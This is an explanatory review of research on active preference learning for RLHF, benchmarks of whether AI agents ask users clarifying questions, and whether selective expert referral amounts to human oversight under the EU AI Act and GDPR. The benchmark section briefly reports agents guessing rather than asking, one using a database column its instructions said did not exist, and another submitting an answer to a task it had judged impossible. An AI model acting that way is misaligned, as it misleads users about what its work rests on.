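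Asghari and colleagues also project that the information-directed method would do as well with one million choices as the offline method would with a billion, a thousandfold saving. They got this figure by fitting a curve to each method's win rates and extending both, the offline one to 5,000 times as many choices as its experiment used. For the projection to hold, the advantage would have to keep growing. Going from 20,000 choices to a million would have to improve the information-directed method as much as going from 200,000 to a billion improves the offline one.

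### Clear differences or close calls

Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) found in *ActiveUltraFeedback* that the most uncertain pairs can be worse for training than random ones. They collected answers to each prompt from 30 language models and compared rules for picking two of those answers, which a large language model then labeled. They used each resulting dataset to train an 8-billion-parameter language model with DPO, and separately to train a reward model.

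| Rule for picking the pair | Average gain of the language model on four benchmarks | Gain of the reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| Most uncertain chance of winning (InfoMax) | 0.016 | 0.297 |
| Two answers that are probably good (DTS) | 0.023 | 0.224 |
| One probably good, one probably bad (DRTS) | 0.127 | 0.312 |
| Largest plausible difference (DeltaUCB) | 0.120 | 0.339 |
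| A large model's answer over a small model's, with no labels (DeltaQwen) | 0.137 | 0.100 |

DRTS and DeltaUCB, the two rules that select pairs with large differences, did well on both measures. Training on 5,000 to 10,000 labels for pairs selected by these rules produced better language models than training on 60,000 labels for random pairs. The reduction in labels was much smaller for reward models, which needed about 40,000 to match the results of training on the full dataset without active selection.

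DeltaQwen produced the best language model in this test without any labels, which complicates the claim that active selection saves them. It treats a 32-billion-parameter model's answer as better than that of a 0.6-billion-parameter model from the same family. Its lead came mainly from one benchmark, and it did much worse under two alternatives to DPO. Still, a developer may not need to pay for human labels when one answer is obviously better.

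Selecting pairs by uncertainty helped at DeepMind and hurt here because the two methods use labels differently. DPO trains the language model directly on each labelled pair, so a pair of similar answers is a poor example. In DeepMind's method, the labels first train the reward model, so a pair can be informative even if it is a poor example for the language model. The reward model then picks the highest- and lowest-scoring of the 16 answers, and the language model also learns from those, without extra labels.

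Selecting pairs with a large predicted difference does not reliably help either. Oh and colleagues selected such pairs, and their active method gave no consistent gain over random pairs. All of their answers came from the model in training, so there were probably fewer large differences to find than among answers from 30 models. Their method did have one benefit with the small Gemma-2B model, where it avoided the severe damage to general abilities that random pairs caused in some runs.

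Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, argue for asking about close calls. They want the reward model to put every pair in the right order. A pair with a reward difference of $\Delta$ takes roughly $1/\Delta^2$ labels to settle, so close pairs need the most. Their rule picks the pair with the largest value of

$$D(z)-|\hat\Delta(z)|,$$

where $\hat\Delta(z)$ is the estimated difference for pair $z$ and $D(z)$ is the margin of error. Once the estimate is further from 0 than its margin of error, the order is settled and the program moves on. A rule that looks only at the margin of error would keep asking about pairs whose order is already clear.

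They prove how much this can save in a simple case with $d$ unrelated pairs, of which one has a small difference $\varepsilon$ and the rest have a difference of 1. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the numbers of labels are

$$\text{margin of error only: }\frac{d}{\varepsilon^2},\qquad\text{Zhao and Jun's rule: }d+\frac{1}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

With 100 pairs and $\varepsilon=0.1$, active selection needs 200 labels instead of 10,000. But half of the 200 go to the one close pair, where choosing the worse answer would lower the reward by only 0.1. A developer who cares about the reward of the final answers could skip most of those labels.

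Zhao and Jun also tested the rule on stored human choices from Anthropic, training only a simple final layer on top of a fixed language model. The resulting reward model predicted held-out choices more accurately with this rule than with five alternatives, including random selection. The rule also tended to do best when they used the reward model to pick the best of eight answers, although some of the differences could have been due to chance.

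Li and Yan (2025), in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, aim queries at the differences that would change the policy. They show how an earlier method can waste its budget when there are three possible answers, one good and two equally bad. The method favours answers whose advantage over a fixed benchmark is uncertain, and then compares two of those with each other. If the benchmark is the good answer and it doesn't come up early, the method keeps comparing the two bad answers, which never shows how either compares with the good one.

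Li and Yan proved that, with probability at least 16%, the method stays far from the best policy for a number of rounds that grows exponentially as the penalty $\beta$ shrinks. If rewards range from 0 to 1 and $\beta$ is 0.05, this takes over 240 million rounds. Always comparing new answers with the starting model's doesn't fully solve this. If the starting model is poor, the new answer nearly always wins, so the comparison provides little information. Li and Yan instead compare an answer from the current policy with one from the previous policy, so the standard rises as the model improves. Their regret bound grows as $T^{(\beta+1)/(\beta+2)}$, which is close to $\sqrt T$ when $\beta$ is small. The proof covers a fixed list of answers to a single prompt, so it doesn't establish how many comparisons a real language model would need.

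### Raters who disagree

Nobody has yet shown a tenfold saving with live raters, and people are less consistent than most simulated raters. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same answer 68% of the time (74% for strong preferences and 59% for slight ones). If each person has a fixed probability of choosing the answer they usually prefer, these rates imply a probability of about 85% for strong preferences and 71% for slight ones. One choice then gives about 0.38 bits of information about a strong preference and 0.13 bits about a slight one.

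Such random inconsistency doesn't necessarily remove the savings. The Bradley–Terry model already treats close pairs as noisy, and DeepMind's simulator drew its choices at random. Lasting disagreement between people is a bigger problem. Suppose half the raters always prefer short answers and the other half always prefer detailed ones. A reward model fitted to everyone's choices will score the two equally. Once all the models in the ensemble predict 50% for a pair, the program will treat the choice as random and stop asking about it, although every rater has a firm preference.

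Standard RLHF makes this mistake by design. As *Judging with Confidence* (2025) points out, it treats people's differing choices as noisy estimates of a single true preference. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) notes that disagreement can also come from ambiguous prompts or different values, and that how developers combine the choices determines which views the model learns.

A simulator with a single reward function, like DeepMind's, cannot represent two groups with opposite tastes. Using several language models as raters may not help much, because they tend to agree with each other. In *TaP* (2025), human raters agreed with each other on nearly 80% of comparisons, and language models on more than 90%. Language models also match people least where people disagree. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), which studied labelling texts rather than comparing answers, the models'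 agreement with a person fell from about 0.89 on clear texts to 0.66 on texts that divided the human labellers.

Needing fewer comparisons can also mean consulting fewer people. If each rater makes 100 comparisons, cutting the total from 200,000 to 20,000 reduces the number of raters from 2,000 to 200. A view held by 5% of raters would then be represented by about 10 people instead of 100. The developer could recruit more raters and ask each for fewer comparisons, but would have to train them all.

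To tell real disagreement between people from random choices, the developer has to know who made each choice or ask the same people again. Asking many people about one pair at least shows how evenly their choices are split. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) collected 25 judgements for each of 500 pairs of answers. At that rate, a budget of 20,000 choices would cover only 800 pairs. Researchers can't easily test this trade-off between judgements per pair and number of pairs on existing data, because very few public datasets have several judgements per item, according to *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026).

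The developer can also choose whom to ask. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, describes methods that select the rater as well as the comparison, favouring people with relevant expertise. Favouring experts makes sense for a medical question with a right answer, but when raters differ in taste, it would only determine whose taste the model learns.

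## Do AI agents ask people the right questions?

AI agents built on language models now carry out whole tasks, such as changing a program or planning a delivery round, from a short written request. The request often leaves out a fact that only its writer knows. This makes the writer the expert, and every question takes some of their time. In tests from 2026, agents often guessed when they should have asked, and when they did ask, they were only slightly more likely to ask about facts that mattered than about facts that didn't. Newer models do much better on one of these tests, so results for a particular model quickly go out of date.

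### Guessing instead of asking

In *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (April 2026) tested agents on 300 tasks, half software changes and half database queries. They started with tasks that leading models could already solve, then hid or muddled three to five essential facts in each. In one task, for example, the agent must find the number of "quick pit stops" without being told how quick. Other requests have several reasonable readings or contain contradictions.

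An agent usually has to start work before it can notice what information is missing. Claude Opus 4.6 asked for 11% of the missing facts when it had only the descriptions of the database tasks, and 61% when it had access to the databases.

In the tests, a Llama 3.3 model simulated the person. It compared each question with a list of the missing facts, returned the stored answer if the question matched one of them, and otherwise replied "irrelevant question".

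The benchmark's score, Ask-F1, penalises both silence and excessive questions. If $P$ is the share of questions that target a missing fact and $R$ is the share of missing facts the agent asks about, the score is

$$\text{Ask-F1}=\frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

An agent that asks one good question but misses three other facts scores 40%, while one that asks 50 questions and uncovers four of five facts scores 14.5%.

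In the table, an agent solves a task if at least one of three attempts succeeds.

| Model | Solved with all facts given | Solved when it has to ask | Questions per task | Missing facts asked about | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Database queries** | | | | | |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86% | 5% | 1.0 | 14% | 22% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86% | 17% | 1.7 | 23% | 32% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% | 35% | 6.6 | 59% | 45% |
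| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91% | 39% | 4.5 | 61% | 58% |
| **Software changes** | | | | | |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 67% | 2% | 1.5 | 24% | 33% |
| GPT-5.4 | 67% | 1% | 1.8 | 27% | 36% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 5% | 2.7 | 36% | 41% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69% | 9% | 4.7 | 35% | 30% |

These drops are so large partly because an agent needs every missing fact to solve a task. If it had an independent 61% chance of asking about each of four facts, it would get all four in only 14% of attempts. Given three attempts per task, it would get all four at least once on 36% of tasks. An 80% chance per fact would raise that 36% to 79%, so a moderate improvement in asking can greatly increase the number of tasks solved.

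The models also failed in different ways. The two GPT models rarely detected that anything was missing. In one case, GPT-5.4 used a database column that its instructions said did not exist. Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes reasoned that a task was impossible but submitted an answer anyway.

The best later models score about twice as high as Claude Opus 4.6 on Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* leaderboard. On 5 December 2026, Muse Wonder 1.0 had a score of 79.7, Claude Fable 5.2 had 77.3, Grok 4.7 had 76.0 and Opus 4.6 had 38.3. The score is apparently the percentage of tasks solved. Opus 4.6 solved only 24% of all tasks in the original paper, so the test or its scoring has probably changed. Progress has not been steady, since Claude Opus 4.8 scores slightly below Opus 4.6.

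### Which missing facts would change the plan?

Every missing fact in HiL-Bench is essential, but in ordinary work many unknown facts make no difference to the decision. Tang and colleagues built Ask2Decide, released in November 2026, to test whether agents can tell which facts matter. It has 43 planning tasks, such as routing vans and assigning nurses. An operator knows facts missing from the records but answers only questions about a specific object, so an agent that asks "Any other constraints?" learns nothing.

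A plan's loss $\ell$ is 1 if the plan is unworkable. Otherwise it is the fraction by which the plan falls short of the best one, up to a maximum of 1. Let $\theta_0$ be the planning problem without a certain fact and $\theta_1$ the problem with it. The *regret* of not knowing the fact is

$$\Delta=\min_x\max\{\ell(x;\theta_0),\,\ell(x;\theta_1)\}.$$

An agent that hasn't asked must choose one plan $x$ for both possibilities, and $\Delta$ is the worst loss of the safest plan. $\Delta$ covers a single decision, while the regret in earlier sections is summed over many. Unlike the value of information, $\Delta$ doesn't depend on how likely the fact is to be true.

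In one task, the records list 11:40 as van 1's return deadline, but today it has to be back by 10:00. Suppose the shortest plan that fits the records is 100 km. The shortest plan that also meets the 10:00 deadline is then about 135 km. The 100 km plan is unworkable if the deadline is 10:00. The 135 km plan works either way, but is 35% longer than necessary if the deadline is 11:40. The regret is therefore 0.35.

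Tang and colleagues pair many of the relevant facts with *twins*, which sound just as important but don't affect the best plan. Van 2 also has an earlier deadline today, 10:40, but the same plan is best with or without it, so its regret is 0. Even bad news can have a regret of 0. In a candy-blending task, the true price of glucose syrup lowers the highest possible profit from $3,250 to $2,800, but the best blend stays the same.

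The table shows results for four models with a simulated operator. The last two columns give the shares of relevant facts and of twins that the operator disclosed before the agent's first plan.

| Model | Questions per task | Unworkable first plans | Average loss when it has to ask | Average loss with all facts given | Relevant facts | Twins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 8.2 | 58% | 0.60 | 0.03 | 52% | 41% |
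| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.9 | 79% | 0.80 | 0.06 | 39% | 32% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5.9 | 81% | 0.82 | 0.26 | 43% | 38% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.6 | 98% | 0.98 | 0.17 | 3% | 0% |

When the models had all the facts, only 5% to 28% of their plans were unworkable, so most of the loss came from missing information rather than poor planning. The three models that asked regularly learned relevant facts only 5 to 11 percentage points more often than the facts' irrelevant twins. On 17 larger tasks, GPT-6.1 Sol asked 11.2 questions per task but learned 37% of the relevant facts and 39% of the twins. Each model attempted each task only once, so small differences between models mean little.

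An agent with a solver could do better by testing possible facts before asking about them. For example, it could check whether an earlier return would ruin the plan for van 1 or for van 2, and ask only about a van whose plan would be ruined. Tang and colleagues suggest using regret to choose questions this way but did not test it.

Agents also ask poorly targeted questions when they operate a web browser for someone. *PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, with a language model playing 44 users. Only 24% of the agents' 609 questions were about a requirement the user had left out. On average, the agents met 69% of the original requirements when given the original instructions, but only 44% when the simulated users phrased the requests in their own words.

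Better questions would recover only part of that loss. In about 60% of the cases that lost points, the user had raised the requirement and the agent acted on it but still got it wrong. Forcing GPT-6 Astra to ask a question did not restore its performance. *AM-Bench* (2026) similarly found that agents asked few questions when a request left constraints unclear, and estimated that asking did little to help them meet those constraints.

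### How people's answers differ from simulated ones

Tang and colleagues studied how people answer an agent's questions by having 19 participants play the operator in 79 sessions covering 22 tasks, with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash as the planner. The participants' replies averaged 24 characters, excluding spaces and punctuation, compared with 35 for an ordinary simulated operator.

People and the simulated operator differed most in how they replied to a wrong plan. In 43% of their replies, people left out the fact that would have corrected the plan, often saying only that it was wrong. The simulated operator left that fact out in 7% of its replies, so an agent talking to it can fix its plan without asking a good question.

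However, the first plan was unworkable more often with the simulated operator (49% of sessions) than with people (33%). After up to two revisions, the figures were 6% and 8%. For the main tests, Tang and colleagues built another simulated operator from the recorded sessions, and it left out the correcting fact in 48% of its replies to wrong plans.

The participants were not professional dispatchers or nursing managers. They had the facts in front of them and could see whether each plan would work, so a busy expert might answer differently.

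These results are a reason to judge an agent's questions by its first plan. GLM-5.3 Flash asked almost nothing, yet rejections and revisions cut its share of unworkable plans from 98% to 58%. In a real delivery round, a mistake in the first plan might strand a passenger before the plan could be revised.

### Training agents to ask

Trinh and colleagues trained Qwen3 32B to ask better questions by giving it a reward of 0.3 for each question about a missing fact and a penalty of 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. At the end of a task, the model also received a reward equal to the share of missing facts it had asked about. Without counting that final reward, a question had a positive expected reward if it had more than a 25% chance of targeting a missing fact.

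After training on 120 tasks of one kind, the model asked better questions and solved more of 30 new tasks of the same kind. Training on database queries also improved its performance on software changes, and vice versa. However, the training reward treats all missing facts as equally important, as they are in HiL-Bench but not in Ask2Decide.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CLEAT*, instead reward a question for improving the result, not for how much it reveals about the user. Their method measures the improvement as follows:

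1. Pause a task at some point and choose a possible question.
2. Run the rest of the task several times with the question and its answer added.
3. Run it several times from the same point without adding the question, although the agent may still ask questions of its own.
4. Subtract the average result without the added question from the average result with it.

The method uses the difference to train both the agent and a small model that predicts which questions are worth asking. The difference can be negative, because an agent may misuse a correct answer. It also changes as the agent learns, so the method keeps measuring it during training.

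With the small model Qwen3-4B, this method gave the highest average score in all ten settings across four benchmarks. Its largest lead over the best alternative was 13.2 percentage points, on a travel-planning test. The method needs many runs from the same point with the same hidden goal. A simulated user can provide them, but a real person can't repeat a conversation without remembering it.

Some systems improve the questions without retraining the model. *CONTRA* (2026) selects questions whose answers would change how the finished program behaves. With GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, it chose questions more accurately than the alternatives. Agents that decided for themselves when to ask often missed necessary questions, and an older method based on disagreements between draft programs asked many unnecessary ones.

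### Several agents sharing one person

Someone who runs several agents at once can become a bottleneck, because answering one agent's question delays the answers to the others. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, October 2026) presents a mathematical model of this problem. Each agent lacks one fact. In each period, it can search its records for the fact or do work that doesn't depend on it. It can also send the person a question and keep searching or working while it waits. The person is available in only some periods and answers at most one question in each. The aim is to minimise the total cost of delays, searches, questions and answers.

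Having other work to do can be a reason for an agent to ask a person earlier. Suppose each period of delay, each question and each answer carries a penalty of 1, and a search carries a penalty of 0.1. The person is available half the time. There is a 50% chance that the fact the agent needs is in the records, and one search will show whether it is. An agent that asks first still searches if the person is unavailable.

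| Other work left | Expected cost of searching first | Expected cost of asking first |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.10 | 3.30 |
| One period | 3.60 | 3.55 |

An agent can work while the person answers, but it can't work and search in the same period. The extra work therefore adds 0.50 to the cost of searching first and only 0.25 to the cost of asking first. Asking first saves very little in this example, but it raises the chance that the person has to answer from 50% to 75%. An agent that asks more often may therefore make better use of the person's time.

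The best question for the person to answer next depends on all the agents. Suppose the person is always available, no agent has other work, and searching and asking use very few resources.

| Task | Cost of each period of delay | Chance that a search finds the fact |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 75% |
| B | 1 | 10% |
| C | 0.5 | 0% |

If only A and B are waiting, the person should answer A, for an expected total cost of 6.10 instead of 6.14. If C is waiting too, the person should answer B, for an expected total cost of 7.36 instead of 7.65. Answering A first would probably leave both B and C waiting, whereas A can probably find its own answer while the person deals with B. A ranking that scores each agent separately would put A and B in the same order in both cases, so it can't be optimal in both.

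Finding the best plan for many agents takes too much computation, so Wang and colleagues add up the costs of smaller problems. Let $V_i$ be the lowest expected cost of task $i$ if it had the person to itself, and $V_{ij}$ the lowest cost if tasks $i$ and $j$ shared the person. The extra cost of sharing is

$$\delta_{ij}=V_{ij}-V_i-V_j.$$

Suppose two agents can only wait for the person, who is available half the time. Their delays cost 4 and 1 per period. The person should answer the more urgent question first, which makes the other agent wait two extra periods on average, at a cost of 1 each, so $\delta_{ij}=2$. The *pairwise policy* estimates future costs by adding all the $V_i$ and $\delta_{ij}$. In each period, it picks the actions with the lowest sum of immediate and estimated future costs.

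In 864 simulated sets of three or four tasks, the pairwise policy cost on average 0.07% more than the best possible plan, and at most 1.87% more. It cost 18% less than always asking about the most urgent task, 31% less than asking in random order and 29% less than searching once before asking.

Most of those savings came from choosing well between searching and asking for each task, not from coordinating the agents. On average, a version that ignored the cost of sharing the person among agents came within 1.24% of the best plan. Coordination mattered more as the number of agents grew, and with 48 tasks the pairwise policy cost 12% less than that version.

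Wang and colleagues also tested the policy with GPT-6.1 Sol agents that chose suppliers and a scripted person who answered their questions. When the person was rarely available and searching was expensive, the policy cost an average of 11% less than the version that ignored sharing. The saving varied widely across the ten sets of tasks, and in the other settings it was at most 2.5%.

The model assumes that agents know which fact they lack and never act on a guess. HiL-Bench suggests that many agents fail because they don't notice that they need to ask.

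### How often agents ask in real use

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined 500,000 sessions with the company's coding agent, Claude Code, across several model releases. Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. New users interrupted it in about 5% of turns and experienced users in about 9%.

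Claude Code most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), and 13% of its stops were to clarify a vague or incomplete request. People most often interrupted it to supply missing technical context or corrections (32% of interruptions). Asking first might have prevented some of those interruptions.

In *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), by contrast, users interrupted Claude Code more often than it asked them for clarification, in 4.5% of turns compared with about 3%. Users also corrected it, rejected its work or reported a failure after about 46% of prompts. The data run up to September 2026 and come from sessions that open-source developers chose to share.

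The two studies covered different users and dates, which may explain the disagreement. Neither measured whether Claude Code asked at the right moments, and many of the complaints were probably about bugs that no question would have prevented. But if questions could have prevented even one in ten of the complaints, Claude Code should have asked more than twice as often as it did.

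## Is consulting an expert a form of human oversight?

Consulting an expert gives people control over the cases that a system refers to them, but not, by itself, over the system, because the system chooses which cases they see. The clinic's specialist could carefully decide 100 letters a week without knowing how the program is handling the other 900.

### Three roles for the same expert

A specialist who labels archived letters is a *source of training data*. The labels influence the program, but the specialist doesn't decide how it treats any particular patient. A specialist who takes over this week's difficult letters is a *decider of referred cases*. An *overseer* can open any letter, including those the program didn't refer, reverse the program's decisions, and switch the program off. Switching it off takes no queries, but the overseer needs evidence to know when to do it.

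Researchers don't always distinguish consulting an expert from human oversight. Su and colleagues present their query method, MixUCB, as a form of human oversight. In some versions, the expert decides the cases that the program refers, but no version lets the expert inspect the cases that the program decides itself. The program also queries the expert less often as its uncertainty falls.

### The case for calling it oversight

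Selective consultation directs an expert's limited attention to the cases where it helps most. In the earlier deferral example, giving the specialist the 100 letters with the largest gains lowered the week's expected penalty by about 56, compared with about 17 for a random 100. If the specialist tried to check all 1,000 letters in the same time, each would get a tenth of the attention.

The person also makes a real decision. A specialist who receives a letter with no recommended answer has to read it, whereas someone who approves a long list of the program's decisions can click through it without thinking. Hospitals use this kind of consultation when junior doctors take difficult cases to senior ones, and the senior doctors are generally seen as supervising. The breast-screening trial described earlier suggests that directing experts' attention can greatly reduce their workload without more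 missed cancers, although a radiologist still read every mammogram.

But the clinic's specialist sees only what the program sends, while a senior doctor can also walk around the ward, read any patient's notes and hear from nurses about a case the junior doctor thought was simple.

### The blind spot

Suppose a clinic's program handles 1,000 letters a week and refers the 100 it is unsure about to a specialist. When the program is confident but wrong, it doesn't refer the letter, so the specialist can't catch the mistake. If the specialist is right on 97 of the referred letters and the program is wrong on 1% of the other 900, the clinic makes 12 mistakes a week. If the program is wrong on 10% of them, the clinic makes 93. The records of the referred letters look the same in both cases, and a perfect specialist would prevent only three more mistakes.

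Other reassuring statistics have the same weakness. A fall in the number of queries may mean that the program has learned a lot or that it has become overconfident. If the specialist disagrees with the program's provisional decision on 30% of referred letters, that may be because the program sorts letters badly or because it is good at identifying the ones it can't sort.

A program with accurate probabilities rarely makes confident mistakes. But an expert who sees only the referred letters can't check whether the probabilities are accurate for the letters the program keeps. Under selective feedback, the program doesn't have the data to check this either.

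### What random audits add

The clinic can uncover these mistakes by having the specialist check randomly chosen letters that the program decided alone. If a share $e$ of those decisions is wrong, the chance that $n$ audits include at least one mistake is

$$1-(1-e)^n.$$

If 1% of decisions are wrong, 100 audits have a 63% chance of including at least one mistake, and 300 have a 95% chance. Rarer mistakes take far more audits to find.

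| Share of unreferred decisions that are wrong | Chance of a mistake in 100 audits | Chance in 300 audits | Audits needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 99.4% | over 99.9% | 59 |
| 1% | 63% | 95% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 10% | 26% | 2,995 |

If the clinic finds no mistakes in $n$ audits, it can be 95% confident only that the error rate is below about $3/n$. After 100 audits without a mistake, the error rate could still be nearly 3%, or about 27 wrong decisions a week.

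The clinic must choose which letters to audit at random, without influence from the program. It should also keep the audit results separate from those for referred letters, or weight them as described earlier, because the two groups differ in difficulty. If the clinic is mainly worried about missing urgent patients, it can audit only the letters that the program marked routine. Audits can also help the program avoid the selective-feedback trap, because each one provides a right answer that the program would not otherwise have received.

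### How much of the budget should go to audits?

Each audit replaces a referral. In the deferral example, the last 40 referrals were each worth only 0.19, so replacing 20 of them with audits loses about 4 a week. If the specialist does the audits before the appointments go out, the audits also correct some decisions, which reduces the net loss to about 1 a week.

Suppose that 50 letters a week mention the symptom from the first selective-feedback example. The program estimates that 2% of these letters are urgent, but the true rate is 20%, so it marks them all routine and misses 10 urgent patients a week. Marking them all urgent would cut the weekly penalty from 100 to 40, so the fault adds 60. The 10 wrong decisions are about 1.1% of the 920 letters a week that the program now decides alone. With 20 audits a week, the specialist has about a 20% chance of finding at least one of these errors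 in any given week, and will find the first after about five weeks on average. Without audits, the fault could last until enough patients came to harm for someone to notice.

A simple model gives a rough idea of the right number. Let $c$ be the loss from replacing one referral with an audit, $q$ the chance that an audit reveals a fault, $H$ the weekly cost of a fault that nobody has found, and $\phi$ the number of new faults per week. With $n$ audits a week, a fault lasts about $1/(nq)$ weeks, so the total weekly cost is

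$$nc+\frac{\phi H}{nq},\qquad\text{which is lowest at}\qquad n=\sqrt{\frac{\phi H}{qc}}.$$

If a fault like this one appears once a year, the clinic should spend about 24 of its 100 queries on audits, or about 12 if it appears once every four years. The clinic can only guess at $\phi$ and $H$, but the square root makes the answer fairly insensitive to bad guesses. The model also assumes that the clinic corrects a fault as soon as the first mistake turns up. The clinic should audit most just after it installs or updates the program, because faults are more likely then.

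The specialist cannot tell from one mistake whether the program has a general problem with a symptom or made a chance error on one patient, and should therefore check more letters about the same symptom. In this example, ten more letters would have an 89% chance of including another urgent patient.

### Do reviewers notice mistakes?

Referrals and audits help only if the reviewer recognises a wrong decision. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. He found that people are mostly unable to do the job the policies give them, and that the promise of oversight makes it easier for governments to adopt faulty algorithms.

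Part of the problem is that people defer to machine advice. Walter (2023), in a policy brief on the EU's AI Act, cites a 2022 online experiment in which participants could not identify and improve an algorithm's incorrect recommendations. Experts are also vulnerable. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues showed 27 radiologists mammograms, each with a suggested rating that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience gave the right rating about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were right 20% of the time and the most experienced 45%.

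Training doesn't reliably solve this. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had each completed 20 hours of training in using AI. The doctors diagnosed six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. Those who received unaltered advice scored 85% on average, while those whose advice contained deliberate errors in three of the cases scored 73%.

People sometimes resist bad advice. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), studied staff who screened calls to a child-welfare hotline in Pennsylvania with the help of a risk score. A technical fault made some scores wrong, and staff were less likely to follow the wrong ones. They also had the caller's account and the family's records, which probably helped. A reviewer who sees only a score and a recommendation has much less information.

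However, Green also reviews evidence that people often override algorithms when the algorithm is right. To judge the quality of the oversight, the clinic therefore needs to know how many of a reviewer's changes were correct, not just how many the reviewer made.

A heavier workload makes reviewers less careful. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman et al., 2025) reports an experiment with 2,784 people in which some participants were asked to correct every AI error they flagged. The extra work made them more likely to accept wrong suggestions. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) cites workplace evidence from patent examiners whose promotions left them with fewer hours per application. They searched less for earlier inventions and granted more patents, which were less likely to be valid.

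Rare errors are also easier to miss. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal screening work over nine months. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When six radiologists later read the same 100 mammograms as a separate set, so that half the cases had cancer, they missed 12%.

This favors selective referral, because a specialist who sees mostly difficult letters has more reason to stay alert. It is also a problem for audits, where nearly every letter is correct. If the specialist misses 30% of the mistakes, 100 audits have about a 50% chance of catching one instead of 63%, and reaching a 95% chance takes 427 audits instead of 299. If the specialist also wrongly objects to 2% of correct decisions, 100 audits would produce about two false alarms and catch fewer than one real mistake on average, so someone else should check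 each objection.

The clinic could reduce deference and inattention by mixing the audits in with the referred letters, without showing the specialist which are which or what the program decided. It could also add a few old letters with known answers to measure how many mistakes the specialist misses. None of these studies tested such a system, so the clinic would have to check that it works.

### What Article 14 of the AI Act requires

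The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems according to their risk. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the current rules on human oversight for high-risk systems. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context.

The clinic's query system would meet only part of these requirements.

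| What the overseer must be able to do | What answering queries provides | What the clinic would need to add |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the system's limits and detect anomalies | Evidence about referred letters only | Random audits and statistics on all decisions |
| Stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on the system | Nothing | Training, and letters read without the program's answer |
| Interpret the output correctly | Some experience with difficult letters | An explanation of what the program's probabilities mean |
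| Disregard or reverse the output in any particular situation | Control over referred letters | Access to every letter in time to change the appointment |
| Stop the system safely | Nothing | A way to stop it, and staff to sort the letters by hand |

Article 14 doesn't generally require a person to check every decision. The exception is remote biometric identification, where at least two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. So a clinic can probably let the program decide 900 letters alone, as long as someone has the information and power to intervene. Making overseers aware of the risk of overreliance may satisfy the article's wording, but the study of trained doctors suggests that awareness alone won't prevent overreliance.

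These rules do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses listed in the AI Act's Annex III, which include emergency triage. For AI in products that have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028. This later date would probably apply to a program that sorts ordinary referrals, if it counts as a high-risk medical device. Systems already in use by the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

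### What the GDPR requires

The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, already applies. *Article 22 Automated individual decision-making, including profiling* gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Waiting months for an appointment could well be such an effect.

The law applies separately to the decision about each patient, so the specialist's work on 100 letters doesn't change the position of the other 900 patients. The clinic would need one of the exceptions, which cover decisions necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the patient's explicit consent. The conditions are stricter when the decision relies on health data, because the clinic would then need explicit consent or a legal basis in a substantial public interest, along with suitable safeguards.

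A patient whose case rests on consent can also demand that a person intervene, and can contest the decision. These requests take some of the specialist's time, but they have the advantage over the program's queries that the program doesn't choose them. If 2% of the 900 patients asked for a review, the specialist would see 18 letters a week that the program had been confident about. Patient requests wouldn't replace random audits, because patients who know they can object are not a random sample.

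A signature from the specialist may not be enough even for the referred letters. The Article 29 Working Party's *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2017), written by European data protection regulators, require meaningful human involvement rather than "just a token gesture", from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the EU's highest court, the CJEU, ruled that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. That case concerned a score that one company passed to another, but a clinic whose specialist nearly always followed the program's score might face a similar argument.

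The GDPR may change, but Article 22 stays as it is until the reform passes. The European Commission proposed reforms in November 2025 that included changes to that article. In March 2026 the campaign group EDRi reported in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) that a draft from the EU's member states appeared to drop those changes. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the member states agreed their negotiating position in October, but talks cannot begin until the European Parliament agrees its own.

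### Who is responsible for the unread letters?

Su and colleagues argue that involving people in decisions makes it clearer who is responsible when something goes wrong. That is reasonable for the 100 letters the specialist decides, but it would be unfair to blame the specialist for the other 900, which the program never sent to them.

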